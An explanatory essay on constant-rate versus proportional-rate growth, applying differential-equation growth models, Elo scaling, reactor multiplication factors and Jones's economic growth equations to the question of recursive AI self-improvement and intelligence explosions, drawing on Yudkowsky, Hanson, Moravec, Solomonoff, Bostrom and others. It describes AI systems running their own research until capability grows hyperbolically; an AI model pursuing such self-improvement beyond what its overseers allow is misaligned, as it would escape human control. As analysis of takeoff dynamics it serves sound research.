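# Constant-rate and proportional-rate progress: when feedback makes improvement exponential

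## Two kinds of progress and the analogies behind them

Something that makes constant-rate progress improves by the same amount in every unit of time, so its graph is a straight line. Under proportional-rate progress, it improves by the same percentage in every unit of time, so its graph is an exponential curve, which starts nearly flat and gets steeper. Exponential curves are typical of processes whose results speed up the process itself, such as money earning interest or bacteria dividing. Writers on artificial intelligence have used the contrast to ask what happens once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The question is now practical because AI companies use their own models for part of that research.

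*Capability* means whatever a process improves, expressed as a number on a stated scale, such as a bank balance or a chess rating. *Effort* means the work done per unit of time to raise capability, such as selection among animals, researchers' labour or computing. A *feedback loop* exists when a rise in capability increases effort, which raises capability further.

### The investor

A simple illustration comes from *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. A man earns $100,000 a year and spends it all, so his cumulative earnings after t years are 100,000t dollars. At a friend's urging, he buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 in interest each year, and he spends the interest too. He has used his earnings to raise his earning power, but only once, so his total now grows as 100,500t,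 a very slightly steeper line.

Now suppose he starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and puts 80% of every coupon into more bonds. His holding grows by 4% a year, so the number of dollars added each year also grows. After t years he has 100,000e^(0.04t) dollars if he reinvests continuously, where e is about 2.718, or 100,000 × 1.04^t if he reinvests once a year. The money doubles roughly every seventeen years.

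Exponential growth can be slow, though. If the man added up his salary from zero, the total would pass this bond fund shortly after the first year and stay ahead until about the 120th, when the fund's exponential growth would overtake it.

Yudkowsky's test for a strong feedback loop is to give an investor an unexpected $10,000 and see whether his later rate of earning changes. Someone who buys a single $100 bond every year, whatever happens, fails the test. His earnings rise slightly over time (at 5% interest, his total after t years is 100,000t + 2.5t² dollars, so after thirty years the bonds have added $2,250 to three million), but the windfall doesn't make them rise faster. Someone who habitually invests half of any money he finds passes. Someone who invests 0.1% of it also technically passes, but his loop is so weak that any stronger one would outgrow it.

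Yudkowsky then applied the test to the computer industry. People told him that progress in chips already fed on itself, because chip engineers use computers. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work on machines from 1998, or were given sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that computing power would double every nineteen months in the first case and every seventeen in the second, instead of every eighteen, because computing was not what held the engineers back. He admitted that he did not work at Intel and was guessing. One reader answered that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought Intel would string old machines together and pay somewhat more, but neither of them had figures. For contrast, he imagined engineers whose own minds ran on the chips they designed. With chips six doublings ahead, they would work 2^6 = 64 times faster by the calendar.

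In the comments on the post, Hanson objected that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without accelerating, and that the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky conceded the point about acceleration, agreeing that a process that feeds back into itself still slows down if returns diminish quickly enough.

### Evolution, science and self-improving AI

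The bonds illustrate a comparison between three much larger processes. Natural selection, acting on hominids (the human line and its close relatives), produced better brains over millions of years. People then built up science and technology while the design of their brains stayed the same. An AI system might one day improve the system that does the improving. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) traces this last idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design an even better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

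Comparing apes, scientists and software requires a description that fits them all. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008) uses the term *optimisation process* for anything that can hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random will almost certainly not make a working car, because working cars are a minute fraction of the possible arrangements. Natural selection repeatedly finds rare arrangements that copy themselves efficiently, and engineers repeatedly find ones that people want. Yudkowsky grants that this description is an approximation, since neither evolution nor human beings have consistent goals.

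Yudkowsky separates the products of an optimisation process from the machinery that improves them. In evolution, cats and butterflies are products, and mutation, recombination and selection are the machinery. A cat is far more complicated than that machinery, and species went on changing while the machinery hardly changed. He calls the part of the process that does the improving but stays the same the *protected level*. Evolution's protected level has sometimes changed. Cells, DNA and sexual reproduction all evolved and then changed how evolution works, and he points out that biologists structure whole histories of life around them. In science, the protected level is the human brain. One discovery leads to another, and writing and experimental method have changed how people think, but a physicist has the same cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers.

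A reader of the essay denied that the brain is protected at all, pointing out that blind people learn to echolocate and use their visual cortex for braille, and that taxi drivers develop a larger hippocampus, which the brain uses for navigation. These changes are real, but they are cases of learning, and the rules by which brains learn have stayed the same. The objection does show that someone has to decide where the optimiser ends and its products begin, which is fairly easy for a brain alone but much harder for a scientist with a library and a computer.

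An AI system that could rewrite all of its own code would have no protected level in this sense. The machine language and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but neither does any designing. Yudkowsky pictures a graph with optimisation going in and optimised products coming out, then folds it in on itself so that the products supply the optimisation. The investor does the same when he reinvests his coupons in bonds. Yudkowsky did not expect every such system to take off. He thought a weak one would achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain. A change that only slightly affected the protected level might also have modest effects. He could believe, for example, that a series of drugs adding five IQ points each would produce an economy that doubled about every seven years.

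He called the whole comparison "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. Hanson was more critical in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008). He wrote that the theory that growth depends mainly on whether an innovation reaches the protected level was new and untested, whereas his own forecasts drew on well-established social science. He added that being able to change one's own machinery does not bring the wisdom to change it usefully. This seems the more damaging point, and the investor example tends to hide it, because anyone can reinvest a coupon, but a system that improves itself has to discover each improvement, and discovery may get harder. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets by using its gains to improve itself again.

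### What a constant effort produces

The argument often appears in a simpler form. *Recursive Self Improvement*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, contrasts an agent that gets "a linear succession of improvements" with one that improves its ability to improve, and so gets exponentially more from each step. By this account, evolution and science should have advanced linearly, because they have protected levels.

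Yudkowsky himself holds instead that optimisers on Earth have exerted constant pressure but yielded products at an accelerating rate, because one innovation opens the way to others. He compares this to a search that jumps from island to island. Good islands tend to lie next to better ones, so the search speeds up even though the searcher's ability to jump stays the same.

Constant effort therefore gives constant-rate progress only if every step takes the same effort. The investor's salary meets this condition because his employer pays him the same sum each year, but in other cases the steps may get harder or easier. Suppose a research programme puts in the same effort every year and completes one step in the first. If every step takes the same effort, the first ten steps take ten years and so do the next ten. If each step takes 10% more effort than the one before, the first ten take about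 sixteen years and the next ten about forty-one. If each takes 10% less, the first ten take about six and a half years and the next ten a little more than two.

A graph of capability against time is therefore not enough to establish whether there is a feedback loop. The curve may bend upward because capability is adding to the effort, or because the problems are getting easier while the effort stays constant. Distinguishing the two requires a separate measurement of the effort. Yudkowsky similarly argued that forecasters who extend historical growth curves should plot the product against the optimisation that went into it, not against time. Growth in a feedback loop also depends on difficulty. A system that devotes all its gains to further gains grows exponentially if each step takes the same effort, and more slowly if the steps get harder.

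Yudkowsky cited hominid evolution against the view that each further increment of intelligence requires exponentially more work. He argued that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on the hominid line and had apparently not needed exponentially more time for each increment. If he is right, better brains did not become drastically harder for selection to find as the human brain evolved.

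The inference requires three assumptions. The first is that selection for brains was not growing stronger, since stronger selection could have masked growing difficulty. A commenter in *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom*, a later LessWrong discussion of the debate, singled out this assumption as worth exploring. The second is that the difficulties of improving brains through small, blind changes to living animals resemble those a programmer or a program faces. The third is that the increments count as equal on some scale.

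### Why the scale matters

The investor's progress is easy to measure because a dollar is the same unit at any balance, but capability has no agreed unit. Ord uses chess to show how much the choice of unit matters. Measured in Elo ratings, the standard scores for chess players, computer chess has improved at a roughly constant rate. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. The ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of the first beating the second. By the usual convention, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one.

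Suppose a program gains 50 points a year and always plays the same opponent, who was its equal at the start. Ignoring draws, its record would be as follows.

| Years | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's rating rises linearly. Its odds of winning grow exponentially, by about a third each year, while its chance of winning rises quickly and then levels off just below 100%. All three measures describe the same games, so whether the program's progress is linear or exponential depends on the measure.

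Whether growth is faster than exponential also depends on the measure. Ord notes that a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not. But for a wide range of measures, changing the scale does not affect whether the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. This holds as long as neither the old measure nor the new one can grow without limit unless the other does too.

Some popular measures of AI fail that condition. The research organisation METR publishes a time horizon for AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes in half of its attempts. Ord likens it to an engineer's mean time between failures. A machine that never fails has an infinite mean time between failures, but its success rate is only 100%. Likewise, a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR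 tests, but it might still lack creativity or need far too many examples to learn anything new.

A scale is especially suited to arguments about feedback if doubling the number on it doubles the effort available for the next improvement. Computing efficiency comes close, because if each AI researcher needs half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Several recent models of self-improving AI use efficiency as their measure, which also avoids having to put a number on intelligence. Ord objects that such a model describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of researchers grows but none of them becomes cleverer.

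## The basic growth equations

One family of equations covers both kinds of progress. If A is capability and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, then

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k scales the rate of progress. The *feedback exponent* p measures how strongly the rate depends on the capability already reached. A 1% rise in A raises the rate by about p%. With p = 0, the rate is k regardless of A (constant-rate progress). With p = 1, the rate is proportional to A (proportional-rate progress).

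To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^p and integrate. Starting from A = 1, the answer for every exponent except 1 is

A = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p))

For p = 1, the solution is the exponential A = e^(kt). It is a straight line for p = 0 (A = 1 + kt), a parabola for p = 1/2 (A = (1 + kt/2)²) and a hyperbola for p = 2 (A = 1/(1 − kt)). The hyperbola's denominator shrinks to zero as t approaches 1/k, so A passes every finite level before that time.

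In the following table k = 0.1, so all four curves start at 1 and at first rise by 0.1 a year.

| Years | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.39 | – |
| 50 | 6.00 | 12.25 | 148.41 | – |

After one year the highest and lowest values differ by about 1%, so these processes would be indistinguishable in a short record with any noise.

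Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p = 0, the first three doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years. With p = 1/2 they take 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years, and with p = 1 they take 6.9 years each. With p = 2 they take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years, and the total stays below 10 years no matter how many doublings are added. This last kind of growth is called *hyperbolic*. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real capability to reach infinity this way. Those who use such models expect them to stop fitting before the critical date, and claim only that a hyperbola may describe a large part of the growth better than an exponential does.

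Any exponent above 1 produces a critical date, after 1/((p − 1)k) years. With k = 0.1, that is 10 years for p = 2, 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that the date recedes as the exponent falls towards 1 but disappears only at 1 itself. He had expected growth to be tame for exponents this close to 1. When the exponent is only slightly above 1, the curve looks like an ordinary exponential for a long time. With p = 1.1, capability after ten years is 2.87, against 2.72 for the exponential.

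Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. One of Moravec's examples is dA/dt = kA(1 + log A), where the extra factor grows more slowly than any power of A. Its solution is a double exponential, e^(e^(kt) − 1), which is finite at every date. With k = 0.1, capability is 5.6 after ten years, 595 after twenty and about 190 million after thirty. The first doublings take 5.3, 3.4 and 2.6 years. Doubling times keep shrinking, but too slowly for their sum to be finite, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually exceeds any number. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough to show that a process will reach infinity at a finite date.

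### Folding in

The exponent depends on two things: how much capability a given amount of effort produces, and where the effort comes from. Let y be the cumulative effort so far, and let A = F(y) be the capability it has produced. If people supply one unit of effort a year, then after t years y = t and A = F(t).

*Folding in* means replacing that outside effort with effort set by the capability already reached. The work done each year is now A instead of 1, so

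dy/dt = F(y)

Only the supply of work has changed. The function F is the same, and each step forward takes as much work as before. Yudkowsky makes this substitution in *Sustained Strong Recursion*.

Suppose capability is the square root of cumulative effort, so that quadrupling the work only doubles the capability. With fixed effort, the capability curve flattens over time. With folding in, dy/dt = √y, and starting from y = 1 the solution is √y = 1 + t/2. Since A = √y, capability now grows linearly. The next table gives the results for four choices of F, each starting from A = 1 so that the system at first supplies exactly as much effort as the people it replaces. Logarithms are natural.

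| Capability bought by effort y | Curve under fixed effort | A after 10 years | Curve under reinvested effort | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log y | log(e + t) | 2.5 | a slightly higher, near-logarithmic curve | 3.3 |
| √y | √(1 + t) | 3.3 | 1 + t/2 | 6 |
| y | 1 + t | 11 | e^t | 22,026 |
| e^y | e^t | 22,026 | 1/(1 − t) | infinite after year 1 |

Feedback barely helps in the logarithmic case. Each additional point of capability takes 2.7 times as much cumulative effort, so a system that works a few times harder than its human predecessors soon uses up that advantage. After a million years, its capability would have reached 16.6, compared with 13.8 under fixed effort.

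Effort proportional to capability therefore gives exponential growth only if fixed effort would have given a straight line. If fixed effort gives a square-root curve, the same feedback produces constant-rate progress, so a straight line on a graph may result from feedback. If fixed effort already gives an exponential, the feedback makes capability reach infinity in a finite time.

The cases in between follow from A = y^r, where r, the *returns ratio*, is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative effort doubles. With feedback, dA/dt = ry^(r−1) × A, and writing y in terms of A gives the original growth equation with p = 2 − 1/r. A returns ratio of 1/2 gives p = 0, a ratio of 1 gives p = 1, and a ratio of 2 gives p = 3/2. Growth is hyperbolic whenever r is above 1, which is also when the fixed-effort curve bends upwards.

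The number 22,026 appears twice in the table because two processes, one with feedback and one without, follow the same curve, e^t. Both satisfy dA/dt = A, so a good fit between this equation and a record of progress does not show that the effort came from capability.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's imagined chip engineers, whose minds are software running on the chips they design, are an example of the bottom row. He supposes that in the ordinary world chip speed grows as e^t, where t could be calendar time or the time engineers spend thinking, building and experimenting. Both fit the record equally well because human brains run at a constant speed, so the two measures have always advanced together. Knowledge of cause and effect favours the second, since chips improve because engineers work on them.

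If the engineers run on the chips they design, they experience time faster as the chips improve. If y is the time they experience, then dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −log(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting point. Chip speed is 1/(C − t), so it grows hyperbolically. With Yudkowsky's figures, the first doubling takes eighteen months. Each later doubling also takes eighteen months of the engineers' time, but the second takes only nine calendar months and the third four and a half, so all the doublings together take three years. This calculation assumes that the engineers change machines once per doubling. If they moved to faster chips continuously, as the equation requires, the first doubling would take thirteen months and chip speed would become infinite after twenty-six.

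The method works for any research curve, including one with interruptions. Yudkowsky imagined chip progress stopping for ten years around 2020. If the engineers were running at 64 times human speed, they would experience those ten years in about eight weeks of calendar time. If laboratory equipment is slower than thought, the equation can use the equipment's speed instead. He called the scenario of sped-up engineers unrealistic and not very interesting by his own standards, because they get faster without getting any cleverer. He doubted that extra time makes up for a worse mind, writing that a chimpanzee cannot do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five.

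Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had made the same substitution nine years earlier. He let computer speed be e^W, where W is the world's knowledge. If people alone produce knowledge, it grows steadily and computer speed grows exponentially, as usual. If computers alone produce it, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. He thought a mixture was most realistic, with people working at a constant pace and computers gradually overtaking them. Growth then looks ordinary until late. If speed doubles every eighteen months when people work alone, then six and a half years before the infinity, computers contribute about 5% as much as people do, and speed is only 5% above the old trend.

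Moravec then criticised his own assumption that speed is exponential in knowledge. This would hold if every discovery multiplied the benefit of all the others, as a better sorting method and a better circuit design do. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and a larger stock of it takes longer to search. He tried weaker assumptions, such as speed growing as e^√W, and the infinity remained. It disappeared only when he made speed proportional to knowledge.

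An older model works through the number of researchers instead of their speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began from the observation that the price of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve every two. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = ac

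Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, on a scale where R = 1 would double the community in a year at the starting price. The constant a is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. When c is large, the squared term dominates, so the model behaves like the growth equation with p = 2, and c reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R.

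Solomonoff put the infinity at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Exact integration gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the falling price of computing. He thought R = 0.1 was a reasonable guess, corresponding to spending ten million dollars a year when ten thousand brain-sized machines cost a hundred million. At R = 0.1, the community doubles after 5.3 years, is ten times its original size after 9.8 years, and is a hundred times that size about six weeks before the infinity.

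He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but still thought at least hundredfold growth very likely within the eleven years. This was less cautious than it sounds, because the equations reach hundredfold growth only shortly before the infinity. If they failed a year before that point, growth would stop at between eleven and twelve times the starting level.

The version usually attributed to Solomonoff is simpler and does not appear in his essay. In Ord's retelling, AI systems take over the research that doubles computing speed, so each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and all finish within four years. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter quotes a 1996 summary by Yudkowsky that also begins with a doubling two years after AI systems match humans.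 Hutter remarks that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would then imply its own breakdown, because progress would speed up rather than slow down as most people expect.

Yudkowsky and Solomonoff assume that computing would improve exponentially with constant effort. Under Moravec's weaker assumptions, slower progress could also lead to an infinity if it still sped up over time. However, the chip industry has kept up its doublings by employing more and more researchers.

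### Testing for a loop

A loop exists if raising capability from outside changes the rate at which the process improves. Yudkowsky's windfall for the investor is an example, and he applies the same reasoning to software. A compiler translates programs into instructions a machine can run. An optimising compiler can process its own code and become faster, but doing so again brings no further gain, because the faster copy finds the same optimisations. Like the single bond, it makes the line steeper once. A loop is sustained only if each gain can produce another.

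Over ten years of progress, a chipmaker gets better computers and also learns how to make better chips. To test whether the computers feed back into research, one has to change the computers while keeping the knowledge the same. Yudkowsky therefore put the chips from the future in sealed boxes, so that researchers could use them without learning how they were made.

A loop can pass this test without accelerating in the economist's sense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as a percentage growth rate that is higher when technology is more advanced, with outside inputs such as human research labour held fixed. In the growth equation, this means p is above 1. The investor's bonds don't meet this definition, because his fund grows by 4% a year whether it holds a thousand dollars or a million. They are still a loop, because a windfall raises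 the number of dollars he adds each year.

Suppose an outsider doubles A from 1 to 2 at the start of the first table, for all four processes. In each case the gift saves the time the first doubling would have taken, which is 10 years for p = 0, 8.3 for p = 1/2, 6.9 for p = 1 and 5 for p = 2. The boosted process then continues along the same curve from a later point. What happens to its lead over an unboosted copy depends on the exponent:

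- With p = 0 it stays exactly one point ahead.
- With p = 1/2 its lead grows in points but shrinks in proportion, from twice the other's capability to 1.6 times after ten years.
- With p = 1 it always has twice the capability.
- With p = 2 the ratio widens, and the boosted process reaches infinity after five years instead of ten.

Someone who could run both copies would therefore learn more from watching the ratio between them than from watching either curve alone.

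### Good, Chalmers, Bostrom and the reactor

Good's 1965 argument is less specific about growth than these equations. He started from a machine better than people at designing machines, but, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes, he had no explicit model. His premise was that such a machine could design a better one, but an explosion also requires the gains to keep up their size. A series of machines with capabilities 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would satisfy the premise, since each is better than its designer, but none would ever reach 2.

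The philosopher David Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, holds that within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Intelligence then rises by the same step in every generation. If generations take equal time, steps of equal points produce constant-rate progress, while steps of equal percentages produce exponential progress. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the scale used to measure intelligence and the length of each generation.

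Yudkowsky illustrates the question with a nuclear reactor, but warns that he is not arguing that minds behave like uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Physicists write this factor as k, but it is different from the k in the growth equation.

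If the multiplication factor is 0.9, each neutron from an outside source leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81 and so on, for a total of ten. At 0.99 the total is a hundred. In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. With each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After the last pull, the factor was 1.0006 and the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes. When Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later, the count had doubled fourteen times and was more than 16,000 times as high.

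About 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late because they come from the decay of fission products. The pile depended on them, because without them the factor would have been 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been 1,200 times faster at the same factor because each generation would have taken much less time.

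In the AI version, gains in capability correspond to neutrons. Suppose engineers improve a system by 10 points, and every gain leads to a further gain half as large. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 points, so feedback doubles the engineers' original gain as the further gains shrink toward zero. With a factor of 1 instead of one half, the system gains 10 points in each generation indefinitely, as it would under Chalmers's thesis. With a factor of 1.1, it gains 10 points, then 11, then 12.1, and so on.

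Yudkowsky uses the factor to sort opinions about AI into three groups. In the first, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below 1 because most problems need exponentially more work for each equal improvement. A system that does 1,000 units of work gets back log(1,000), or 6.908, and reinvesting that return raises it only to 6.915. In the second, "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above 1. On this view, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades because people reinvest what they learn, and no single AI system could contribute more than a small part of that effort. Growth would speed up gradually as machines took over more of the work. In the third, "intelligence explosion", the factor is well above 1 and the generations are short, because an AI system can reinvest in its own hardware and algorithms, which people have never been able to do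 with their brains.

These labels can obscure the fact that the reactor comparison covers only exponential growth. With a constant factor above 1, a chain reaction grows exponentially, so its feedback exponent is always 1. Even a factor of 2.3, which Yudkowsky gives as typical of a nuclear weapon, produces very fast exponential growth that does not become infinite in finite time. An AI "explosion" in the reactor's sense might likewise be exponential growth with a short doubling time.

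Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research. He measures capability by the logarithm of how cheaply a system completes a fixed set of tasks. The reproduction number is the *recursive gain* divided by the rate at which further improvements get harder to find. The recursive gain is the proportional rise in research productivity from a small improvement, counting only the part that survives testing and makes it into the next system. When the reproduction number is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away.

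If gain and hardening are constant and there is no delay, Burtsev's model reduces to the growth equation for efficiency, with p = 1 + gain − hardening. With a hardening of 1, a gain of 0.5 makes both his ratio and p equal to 0.5, and a gain of 1.2 makes both equal to 1.2. A ratio of exactly 1 gives p = 1, which is steady exponential growth. A critical research process, by Burtsev's definition, is therefore already growing exponentially in efficiency, unlike a critical reactor, which holds a constant level.

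Adding researchers or computing power raises k in this model but does not change the ratio. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A laboratory with p = 1 and k = 1 multiplies its capability by 2.7 every year, but its proportional growth rate never rises. One with p = 1.1 and k = 0.01 is on a hyperbolic path, yet takes 67 years to double its capability for the first time.

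Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the rate at which intelligence rises as optimisation power divided by *recalcitrance*. Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Suppose the system supplies its own optimisation power in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, p = 1. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two cancel and p = 0. If it halves, p = 2. Feedback affects only optimisation power, and recalcitrance may rise or fall for other reasons.

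### Hanson's objection

Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky over the word "recursive" was about this distinction between having a loop and accelerating. In a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson describes tools that help improve one another in a circle, so that A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. Such circles are common and contribute to growth, but he thought the bursts of improvement they cause usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

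Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and on-screen editing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else, but the tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users, which a few brilliant ideas cannot replace.

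A small calculation shows that he was right about the mathematics. Suppose two tools both start at quality 1, and each improves at 0.1 times the square root of the other's quality. Each helps the other without end, and both gain more points every year, but their percentage growth keeps slowing. Since they stay equal, both follow the p = 1/2 column of the first table, with growth falling from 10% a year at the start to 6.7% after ten years and 5% after twenty.

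Burtsev extends his ratio to several laboratories that learn from one another. Two identical laboratories might each have a ratio of 0.6 from their own work, which is too low for either to sustain acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.5 from the other's improvements, the combined ratio is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, and the pair amplifies its gains. Weaker mutual help could leave the combined ratio below 1, and the pair would still be unable to sustain acceleration.

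Yudkowsky replied that by "adding a recursion" he meant folding in, which replaces y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), rather than acceleration or a loop of growth factors. He wrote that the process can be stuck for a billion years if F is flat. He also claimed that with sublinear returns the folded version would be slower than the original, but that is true only while the system supplies less effort than the people it replaced. In the second table, the system starts out supplying as much effort as they did, and even the logarithmic and square-root curves rise faster after folding in.

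Hanson found this definition hard to square with Yudkowsky's examples. If folding in is a change of equation, a process either has undergone it or has not, yet Yudkowsky had called Engelbart "not recursive enough", which suggests a matter of degree. And his discussion of Intel contained no differential equations, only the question of whether better computers would help engineers make better computers. Yudkowsky replied by comparing Engelbart's work to buying bonds with a low coupon, because his tools did too little to speed up his work on the next ones. For Intel, he said, the test was whether far more or far less computing power would change its progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson asked where the line between the two lay. He allowed that Yudkowsky might define it in a very simple model, but did not see how to extend the definition to realistic ones.

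Yudkowsky's own guesses are enough to put numbers on the two words in the simple model. Ten years of progress at one doubling every eighteen months multiplies computing power by about a hundred. He guesses that computers this powerful would shorten Intel's doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen, a 6% gain in pace. On average, then, a 1% improvement in computers raises the pace by about 0.012%. For engineers who run on their own chips, the same improvement raises it by 1%.

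Neither man mentioned that if fixed effort really did give exponential progress, even 0.012% would make ordinary chipmaking hyperbolic, with p at about 1.012 and an infinity some 175 years away. The engineers living on their chips would reach it in 26 months. Both cases are past the mathematical threshold, and the practical difference between them comes entirely from the strength of the feedback.

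## Models in which ideas get harder to find

Yudkowsky's chip calculation assumes that constant effort improves technology exponentially. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, which won him a Nobel Prize in 2018, makes the same assumption. Romer began from the observation that ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) illustrates this with office work. A million workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and each discovery can make everyone richer.

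If A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers, the research part of Romer's model is

dA/dt = δLA

where δ is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is. With a fixed L, this is the growth equation with p = 1, so a fixed research force produces exponential growth. Each researcher raises technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. If the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate doubles too, and it stays doubled.

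*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the history of the industrial countries contradicts models of Romer's type, in which growth should speed up as research effort rises. Research effort in these countries rose after the Second World War, while growth rates stagnated or fell, as *Growth Without Scale Effects* also points out. American income per person grew by 1.75% a year between 1870 and 1929 and by 1.95% a year between 1950 and 1994, according to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002).

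Romer's equation is also fragile, because a fixed research force gives exponential growth only if the exponent on A is exactly 1.

### Jones's equation

Jones kept Romer's account of ideas but loosened both exponents:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The letters A, L and δ mean the same as before. The two new parameters describe separate ways in which research can yield less than Romer assumed.

- λ measures the *stepping-on-toes effect*. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.75, they make 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as much, because some of them duplicate one another's work and all of them have to coordinate. The loss comes from working at the same time, so a team that works for twice as long does not suffer it.
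- β measures the *fishing-out effect*. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so the same number of people achieve a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. Each doubling of A divides their percentage growth rate by 2^β.

With λ = 1 and β = 0, the equation is Romer's. When β is above 0, each equal percentage gain takes more work than the last. Steps of equal size get easier if β is below 1, stay equally hard if β is 1, and get harder if β is above 1. The claim that ideas are getting harder to find may refer to either percentage gains or equal steps, and it can be true of one but not the other. Jones sometimes writes φ for the exponent 1 − β, which is negative when equal steps get harder.

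A β measured on human researchers may not hold for machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes fishing-out from the *burden of knowledge*, the growing amount that a scientist must learn before contributing anything new. The burden of knowledge comes from the limits of human minds, so an AI system that could absorb far more of the literature might escape it. Fishing-out depends on which ideas remain to be discovered, so it would slow a machine as well.

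### Three sources of researchers

Suppose first that the number of researchers never changes. Jones's equation is then the growth equation with p = 1 − β, and its solution is

A^β = A₀^β + βδL^λ t

where A₀ is the starting level. After a long time the starting level hardly matters, and A grows as t^(1/β). If β is 1, fishing-out exactly offsets the help that researchers get from earlier discoveries, and the result is a straight line. The curve flattens if β is above 1 and steepens if β is between 0 and 1, but it is not exponential for any positive β.

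Now let the research force grow at a rate n. The percentage growth rate of technology is δL^λ/A^β, which is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λn, and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of A. Technology therefore settles into exponential growth at the rate

λn/β

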